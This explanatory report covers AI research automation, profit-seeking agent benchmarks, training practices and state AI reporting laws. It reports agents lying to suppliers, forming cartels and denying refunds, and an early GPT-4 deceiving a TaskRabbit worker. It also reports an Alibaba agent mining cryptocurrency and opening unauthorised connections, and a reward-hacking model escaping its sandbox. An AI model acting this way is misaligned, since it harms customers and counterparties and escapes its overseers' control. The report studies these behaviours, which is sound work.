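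RAND's finding covers only the systems that labs have disclosed. METR's study fills part of this gap for Anthropic because its investigators saw internal documents on autonomous research. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data.

Sarma and colleagues also find that companies do not systematically report how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's index is an attempt to measure the first. The third would be the most useful for judging autonomy, because an agent that thinks of an experiment but writes no code has more influence on the research than one that writes all the code for someone else's idea.

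AI can speed up development a great deal before it reaches this kind of independence. METR (2026) explained in May that one of its objections to Anthropic's February risk report was that the argument overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate R&D before fully automating it. Its November findings describe such a case, with models improving about twice as fast while people remained in control of the research. A lab that watches only for when a model can replace its researchers could therefore miss a large acceleration.

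Observers disagree about how long people will keep that control. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising and humans continue to set the direction. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

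Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. Anthropic's staff have probably handed over the easiest tasks first, which would make the later ones slower to automate. But a better model could take over many of them at once, as may have happened between February and August. The last step, from AL4 to AL5, depends both on the model's ability and on whether the company decides to stop supervising the work.

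## Tasks that tell a model to make money

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a June 2025 account of a shop run by a model, says that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life". Readers can't easily tell from headlines whether models can earn money, because people use the phrase to mean four different things.

| Type of task | Where the money is | Example |
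|---|---|---|
| Profit as a score | In a simulation only | Vending-Bench |
| Priced task | In a price that someone put on the job, which nobody pays the model | SWE-Lancer |
| Real trading | In real sales and purchases | Project Vend |
| Resource acquisition | In funds or computing power that the model might obtain for itself | RepliBench |

A model can do well on tasks with a price attached without having to find a customer. It can also make a large profit in a simulation but fail to open a bank account in its own name.

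### How Vending-Bench works

The best-known profit test comes from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, set out to measure whether a model can keep doing a simple job for a long time. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for its vending machine. It then has to keep the machine stocked:

1. The agent uses a search engine to find popular products and the addresses of wholesalers.
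2. It emails a wholesaler. Overnight, another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the wholesaler's reply, using facts about the real company.
3. The agent orders goods by email, and they reach its storeroom a few days later.
4. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
5. Each morning it learns what customers bought and whether it has new email.

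Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent can see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has tools for keeping notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

A formula decides how much customers buy. In simplified form, the number of units sold in a day is

$$q \approx q_0\left(1+\varepsilon\,\frac{p-p_0}{p_0}\right)m$$

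where *p* is the agent's price, *p*₀ a normal price for the product, *q*₀ the sales at that normal price, and ε the elasticity, a negative number for how strongly buyers react to price. The factor *m* covers the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods on offer. Suppose a can normally costs $2, sells ten a day and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% more, sales fall by 30% to seven. With a wholesale price of $1, daily profit barely changes, from $10 to $9.80. The simulation also adds random noise, so the agent needs patience to find out which prices work.

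The score in this first version was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold goods at their wholesale price. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person who worked on the task for five hours reached $844. But only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more cash than the $500 it began with. Much of Sonnet's net worth was unsold stock.

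All the models had runs that collapsed, often because the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. The agent only needed to wait a few hours, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, o3-mini began typing its tool commands as ordinary text and didn't use a tool for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with "total legal destruction" at one second's notice over goods that had in fact been delivered.

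A full memory does not explain these failures well. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up. Across all models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. In a separate trial with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

Backlund and Petersson also had a safety reason for the test, since an AI system would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous. They recognised that developers might optimise their models for such a benchmark and so improve the ability it was meant to monitor.

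### What changed in Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena

The early collapses have become much rarer among leading models, and Andon Labs has made the test harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, each run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, promise one product and deliver another, or go out of business. Deliveries can be late and customers can demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count. An agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days and not finish the year.

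Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Each average in that comparison covers six runs, while the leaderboard page gives five, and both are small samples. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 was $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the margins of error were $2,094 and $1,181, so their order means little.

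According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the result of Astra, the top scorer. The agents don't pay for their own computing, which costs $810 in fees for a year of the test with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If they did, Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol would shrink from about $1,090 to about $380.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games against Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. All three models made less than they had alone, with GPT-6 Sol's average falling by 27% to $10,530. An Arena balance therefore can't be compared with a solo balance.

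### What Claude Opus 5 did

In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 had set a record with a mean balance of $11,182 in a year of competition, while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints. The article conflates two tests. In its September comparison, Andon Labs lists $11,182 as the average of Opus 5's solo runs of Vending-Bench 2, and says the model proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in Arena, the competitive version. Solo runs have no competitors, so cartels and broken agreements with rivals cannot have contributed to the $11,182. Invented bids could have contributed, because agents negotiate with suppliers in both versions.

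The conduct is well described. Opus 5 told suppliers about competing quotes that did not exist. At one point it recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing products among the competitors. It broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one.

Over the six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned, correctly for the simulation, that ignoring refund emails saved money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Agents could also report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed.

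### Whether the prompt or the model explains the conduct

The instructions encourage some of this behaviour. Andon Labs tells each agent that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely" on that balance. A person given these instructions who then saw that complaints to management had no effect might also conclude that nobody cared how the money was made.

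Other models received the same task and behaved differently. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. Unintentional recall errors, which are common, don't count.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
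| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The prompt alone therefore can't explain the lies. Nor does a high score require them, since the model with the highest balance told none.

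Some lies did get Opus 5.5 lower prices. When its soda supplier refused to go below $1.35 a can, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

Anthropic's models have also behaved differently from one version to the next on the same task. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena, steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported none of the deception the company had seen in earlier Claude models, and fewer cartels, but also lower earnings. Two weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported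 that the lies to suppliers had returned. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The task stayed much the same, so differences in training are the most likely cause of these changes.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 named weak robustness against adversarial agents as one reason for the model's lower score. An agent can lose money by believing others' lies, whether or not it lies itself, so the result is not clear evidence that honesty reduces earnings.

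Comparing models under one prompt shows that the model matters, but not how Opus 5 would behave under different instructions, which could make a large difference. TechRepublic points to the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. Researchers could run Opus 5 again with a rule against lying, then with management that responds to reports, and then with both. If the lies stopped, a company could prevent them with better instructions. If they continued despite the rule, the model would be breaking explicit rules for profit, which is a much more serious fault.

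All of this happened in a simulation, and an agent that suspects this may treat lying to a simulated supplier as a move in a game. Tests with real customers avoid this problem but have others.

### Project Vend and other real shops

For about a month in March and April 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to its prompt, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, owned a vending machine, had the task of generating profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

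Claudius sold to real customers for real money, but its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money, mostly because it gave too much away and made careless mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Employees persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it gave some goods away for free. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought a batch and priced them below cost. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

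At the end of March, Claudius imagined a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then began claiming to be a person. It said it would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior.

Claudius's mistakes were almost the opposite of Opus 5's. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius too willing to please its customers, whereas Opus 5 treated customers as a cost. The models are more than a year apart, but the conditions also differed. Claudius dealt with colleagues who haggled in a chat channel and enjoyed tricking it, while Opus 5 dealt with simulated customers whose complaints had no consequences. Nobody has published a comparison of one model in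 both settings under the same instructions, so it is uncertain how well simulated misconduct predicts real misconduct.

Project Vend continued with better tools and newer models. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the weeks of losses had largely ended and that it had opened shops in New York and London. The same month, it tested the idea with journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, using one agent to run a kiosk and another to act as its chief executive. The agents had $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined.

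Anthropic was not the only company with such a shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with agents making all the business decisions. A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has models invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. Eight of the online shops on its page, including one for funeral programmes, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. These results are far below the simulated $15,515, though they are a snapshot, and new businesses run by people often start with losses too. The simulation supplies the machine with customers, whereas a new website has to attract them.

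### Tasks with a price attached

Benchmarks that put a price on each job also leave out finding customers. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 programming jobs that companies had posted on Upwork, a website for freelancers, for a combined $1 million. If a model's solution passes the tests, the benchmark adds the job's price to the model's hypothetical earnings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, reached about $400,000.

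SWE-Lancer weights each task by its price, so a $32,000 job counts as much as 640 jobs at $50. A model that solves a few expensive tasks can therefore outscore one that solves many cheap ones. This is a reasonable way to reflect difficulty and usefulness, but the benchmark leaves out other things a freelancer has to do, such as winning the contract, asking what the client wants and collecting payment.

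GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is less directly about making money. Its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan, come from 44 occupations that matter to the American economy. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, rather than a sum of money. A high score suggests that people would pay for such work, but it is weak evidence that an agent could run a business by selling it.

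### Whether a model could obtain resources for itself

Safety researchers have asked since at least 2023 whether a model could earn enough money to keep itself running. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team combined the model with a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then examined whether this system could make money, copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown. The team concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at this, though the versions it tested had no special training for the task.

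In one famous episode, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have impaired vision. Researchers were helping the model at several steps, although people often cite the episode as a case of an AI hiring a human by itself.

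The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the RepliBench benchmark in April 2025. It breaks self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto other computers, and staying there for a long time. Testers run its 65 tasks, divided into 20 groups, in controlled conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first round, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. It could rent computing power from a cloud provider, for example, but models struggled with the identity checks that banks and similar services require.

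RepliBench gave each model ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them worked. If *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$P_{10} = 1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of passing, because it needs to succeed only once in ten attempts. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for an agent that can fail unnoticed, but too generous for one that has to deceive a bank, which might close the account after the first failure.

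In December 2025, the Institute reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Failure at any one of the four abilities could still stop a model from supporting itself, so the weakest result is more informative than the average across tasks. Vending-Bench complements these tests by measuring the steady income that an agent would need once it had an account and a computer, both of which its agents receive at the start.

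### Who runs the profit tests, and when

At least three developers have used Vending-Bench scores in their release material. xAI presented Grok 4's score at its launch in July 2025, Google included a score of $5,478 in its table for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and Anthropic has discussed results in system cards, including the one for Opus 4.8. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from Andon Labs' website. OpenAI has mainly contributed benchmarks with priced tasks.

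Andon Labs runs the tests for its leaderboard itself, so these profit scores come from an outside company, unlike most self-improvement results in system cards. It also works with the developers it tests. It was Anthropic's partner in Project Vend and has put machines in AI companies' offices. Its reports on Claude have still been unflattering, which suggests the relationship has not kept it from publishing bad news.

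The dates show that some tests took place before release. Andon Labs published its findings on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released the system card. Even the shorter original test took five to ten hours per run, and reading the records takes longer, so Andon Labs must have had the model in advance. Its report on Opus 5.5 came two days after the launch, so it could have used either early or public access.

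Readers cannot learn from a system card or the leaderboard how many earlier checkpoints a lab has run through the same simulation, or what the lab did with the records.

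## Whether these tasks are also used to train models

AI companies very probably train their models on some AI research tasks, but the public record doesn't show whether they also train models to run businesses for profit. Independent researchers have trained models on both kinds of task. This section calls a claim documented if developers or researchers have published it about their own work, inferred if it follows from other facts, such as what labs buy, and unknown if the known facts fit either answer.

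The answer matters because training, unlike testing, can strengthen any cheating that a score rewards.

### How a profit score could teach a model to lie

In Run C, an invented run, the reward is a simulated business's final balance. Suppose the model can get a lower price by telling a supplier about a rival offer that doesn't exist, and nothing in the simulation penalises the lie.

One common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a paper on agents in simulated markets, uses groups of eight sessions. Each session receives credit *A* according to how far its reward *R* is above or below the group's average:

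$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

If the model lies in two of the eight sessions and ends each with $1,200, while the six honest sessions each end with $1,000, the average is $1,050. Each lying session then gets a credit of +150, and each honest one gets −50. Training makes everything the model did in the lying sessions more likely, including the lie.

The effect starts slowly if lies are rare. A model that lies in 1% of sessions has an 8% chance of lying at least once in a group of eight, and training can't reinforce lying in a group without a lie. Once the model lies in a quarter of sessions, 90% of groups include at least one lie. A short training run could therefore show no change even if a longer one would.

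Penalties deter lying only if they outweigh the gain on average. In this example a lie earns $200, so a $1,000 penalty for each detected lie works only if the checker catches more than one lie in five. Training would also favour the lies that the checker misses.

### What experiments have found

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at money-making tasks. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a model that negotiates with several buyers. Its reward depends on how well it follows the rules and how much of the possible gain from each deal it secures for the seller. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's reward from −0.329 to 0.407, above the scores of two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.369) and GPT-5.4 (0.309). A high score on a profit test may therefore come from practice on similar tasks rather than from greater general ability.

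The experiment closest to Run C is in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, the Alibaba model mentioned earlier, on four simulated small businesses and held back a fifth for the final test. A business decision may take weeks to show results, which makes it hard to tell which decision caused them. The researchers therefore restored a business to its exact state on a morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the model continue from there four times. The random events were also the same in all four continuations, so any difference in the results came from the model's choices.

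*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* addresses whether training for profit leads to cartels, a question neither experiment was designed to answer. Its prompt tells agents to maximise total profit and never mentions competition, collusion or punishment. High prices alone don't prove that a cartel exists, so the researchers compared the profits of an agent that broke from the usual pattern with those of a copy that did not. If rivals retaliate, breaking away may be unprofitable. Simple learning programs without a language model punished such behaviour in a pricing game. In a trading market they did not, and the paper attributes their result to a bias in how they learned. A lab that trained agents for profit would have to test for collusion separately, because the agents' balance would not reveal it.

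Evidence on whether models lie is mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answered a neutral question to show that it knew what the customer was entitled to, such as a refund. It then received a private business objective that favoured refusing the customer, but no instruction to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight areas tested.

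The researchers then used the same cases for training. No reward aligned with the company's interests raised the rate of lying beyond noise, while training for honesty lowered it significantly. This is direct evidence that a business reward does not always make a model more deceptive. The agents may have had easier ways to serve the company that would not count as lying, such as not mentioning the refund. Training that graded the deception itself did not make models lie more often under the business incentive. It did make their lies more likely to succeed in conversations without that incentive, which a lab would have missed if it only counted lies.

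Anthropic found a much larger effect from training on faulty tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its isolated computing environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. Anthropic concludes that rewarding a lot of cheating can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task.

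In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was adding too many disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. It was also writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

Training may not cause every fault that appears during it. In a later review, Anthropic found cases of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning records, but these cases did not become more common as training went on. The company took this as a sign that its training environments did not directly encourage such reasoning.

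### Alibaba's ROME agent

A model may also seek resources during training without being asked. Alibaba's technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent called ROME that did this.

The agent used some of the chips assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control. The first sign was a burst of security violations that Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported from the team's training servers. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

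None of the prompts asked ROME to mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks did not require it. Nobody scored ROME on the cryptocurrency it mined, so it was not doing a money-making task. The report calls the behaviour a side effect of using tools freely under reinforcement learning.

The mining during reinforcement learning is documented, but it is unknown whether training made it more frequent. Mining would not normally help an agent repair software or place an order in a simulated shop, so it is hard to see how it would have earned a higher reward. The violations also followed no clear pattern over time, whereas a behaviour that training kept rewarding should become more common.

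Alibaba's researchers disclosed the case in a section on safety data within a long technical report. The general press had covered it by March 2026, when ETV Bharat published *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026). The researchers responded to the mining by collecting examples of unsafe behaviour and building a system to test for it. A firewall, rather than monitoring of the agent, gave them their first warning, so a team with weaker network security might not have noticed the mining.

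### What developers say about their training tasks

The ROME report describes training data that included software repairs, a simulated online shop with real product catalogues, and simulated file and billing systems. In the shop, the agent searched for products, chose options and placed orders, and an automatic check confirmed that it had bought the right item. These tasks involve business software, but they score the agent on following a customer's request, not on profit.

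Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is much more general. Its section on training names techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but no individual tasks. The card lists Vending-Bench 2 among its tests of ability, along with AI research tasks such as writing kernels and training a language model. Their use as evaluations is not evidence that Anthropic also trained on them.

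One correction in the card does identify training tasks. Anthropic first stated that it had used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle benchmark, to train the model. It then clarified that it had also trained on puzzles from the public test set. Its reported score came from a separate set that the model had not trained on.

Anthropic's 2026 account of its security efforts reports that by that spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could exploit. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer. The account doesn't identify the tasks, so readers can't tell whether any of the faulty environments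 involved research or business.

Anthropic has made one relevant denial about business tasks, writing in its December 2025 update on Project Vend that it "didn't specifically train a new model to be a shopkeeper". This leaves open whether the general-purpose Claude models that ran the shop had practised on simulated businesses during their ordinary training.

### What labs buy from outside firms

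Labs also buy training environments. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for Epoch AI, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks if none of it were spent on the software they run in.

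Much of the growth is in office work. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that labs pay startups to copy popular programs such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can learn to use them. Barber and Denain's examples include filing an expense report and updating a customer's record. Like Alibaba's simulated shop, these tasks have a correct result that a program can check. None of the examples involves running a company to maximise its balance.

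The evidence is stronger for AI research tasks. The company Prime Intellect has offered to pay for new environments, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Barber and Denain also report that labs build some environments themselves because they have expertise in fields such as AI research. Labs have plenty of suitable problems, too, since their engineers produce failed experiments and slow code every day. We can infer from this that at least some leading labs train on self-improvement tasks. The interviews don't show which labs do this or how much of their training it takes up.

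Even the sellers may not know how labs use their products. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say whether customers used an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce examples of good work for a model to imitate. An employee at another startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn how the products are used, because labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights and keep some work in-house to hide their priorities. Palazzolo reports in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that Anthropic has tried many suppliers, so a single supplier would probably see only a small part of its training.

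### Whether labs train for profit tests

Several labs have used Vending-Bench scores to promote new models, which gives labs a reason to optimise their models for the benchmark. Backlund and Petersson warned that they might do so. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs look for tasks that are valuable and easy to quantify, and tasks scored on profit meet both criteria.

There are also practical reasons not to train on these tasks. A run of the original Vending-Bench used about 25 million tokens, so one group of eight runs would use about 200 million. An agent in training might also learn to exploit the weaknesses of the language model that plays the suppliers, instead of learning to trade. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said resistance to this kind of cheating was the most important quality of an environment. Shorter simulations that start in the middle of a business's life,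 as in the experiment with small businesses, would use fewer tokens but would not reduce the cheating.

Models have become much better at Vending-Bench since 2025, but either training on simulated businesses or better memory and planning on long tasks could explain this. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Claude Opus 5, which is weak evidence that Anthropic was not training mainly to raise this score. Outsiders have only weak evidence, so they don't know whether any leading lab trains its models on profit.

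### Claims that public documents neither confirm nor rule out

Labs probably have the records to answer many of these questions. OpenAI has said that it focused its monitoring partly on reinforcement learning runs of its most advanced models, because it considered them among its highest-risk work. When Anthropic looked for security incidents in 2026, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments. No known public document confirms or rules out the following claims:

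- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has used the balance of a simulated or real business as a reward in training.
- A lab has trained a model on Vending-Bench or a close copy of it.
- Training on business tasks caused the lies and price cartels that Andon Labs observed in Claude models. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, but has not linked the cartels to any particular environment.
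- Self-improvement tasks make up a large share of any leading lab's reinforcement learning.
- A lab has trained a model on the records of its own AI research agents.

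## What the law makes labs report

The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose duties when a lab releases a model, places it on the European market, uses it internally or has a serious incident. Training a model on a simulated business is none of these events, and the laws do not require a lab to report each run of an agent. A law can therefore apply to both the lab and the model without requiring any report of the run.

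*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* traces this design to product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the risks come from customers' use. Other dangerous industries are regulated differently. The American nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

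The paper examined four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. The texts leave it unclear when internal use counts. Assessments at fixed times miss changes in models that a lab keeps modifying. Regulators also have no independent way to learn which models a lab is running. Since then, New York has finalised its law and Illinois has passed one, which closes part of the third gap.

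### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), SB 53 for short, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Post-training counts towards that total. Most of the duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, a group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. These large developers have three reporting duties:

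- When they release a model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Lending a model to an outside tester does not count as a release.
- Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A lab may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.
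- Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, they must report it to the same office. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Smaller frontier developers have this duty too.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The policy must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the lab's oversight.

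The public can read the policy and the release report, but California exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly overview of incidents with the companies' names removed. SB 53 does not require a similar overview of internal use.

How much a lab has to report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

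Neither self-improvement nor making money is on this list. A lab has to consider them only as possible causes of a listed harm, for instance if a research agent might escape the lab's control. If an agent cheated real suppliers out of a few thousand dollars, the loss would fall far below the threshold. Price-fixing, which Claude models have attempted in simulations, isn't among the listed crimes.

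The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

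Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency during training and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. If the same thing happened at a lab covered by SB 53 and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report the incident as long as it reasonably decided that the connection either was not a deceptive technique or did not show a higher catastrophic risk.

The state may also get information from employees. SB 53 forbids labs to punish certain staff for telling the authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training environments may not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

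### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as SB 53.

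Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The act shares those thresholds and definitions. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how much a state can check.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
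| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration from 2027, safety policy and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Who can change the three-month schedule | The lab | The lab, if the office agrees | The lab, if the agency agrees |
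| Registration of large labs | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading labs. The penalties may matter less to them than the publicity of a lawsuit. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report.

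New York, like California, keeps internal-use summaries from the public, but it allows its office to share them with other authorities. California's SB 53 mentions sharing only incident reports and employees' reports. New York's office may also consider requiring labs to report or publish further information. If it finds that the information would help safety and transparency, it could ask for details of particular kinds of run without a new law.

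Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

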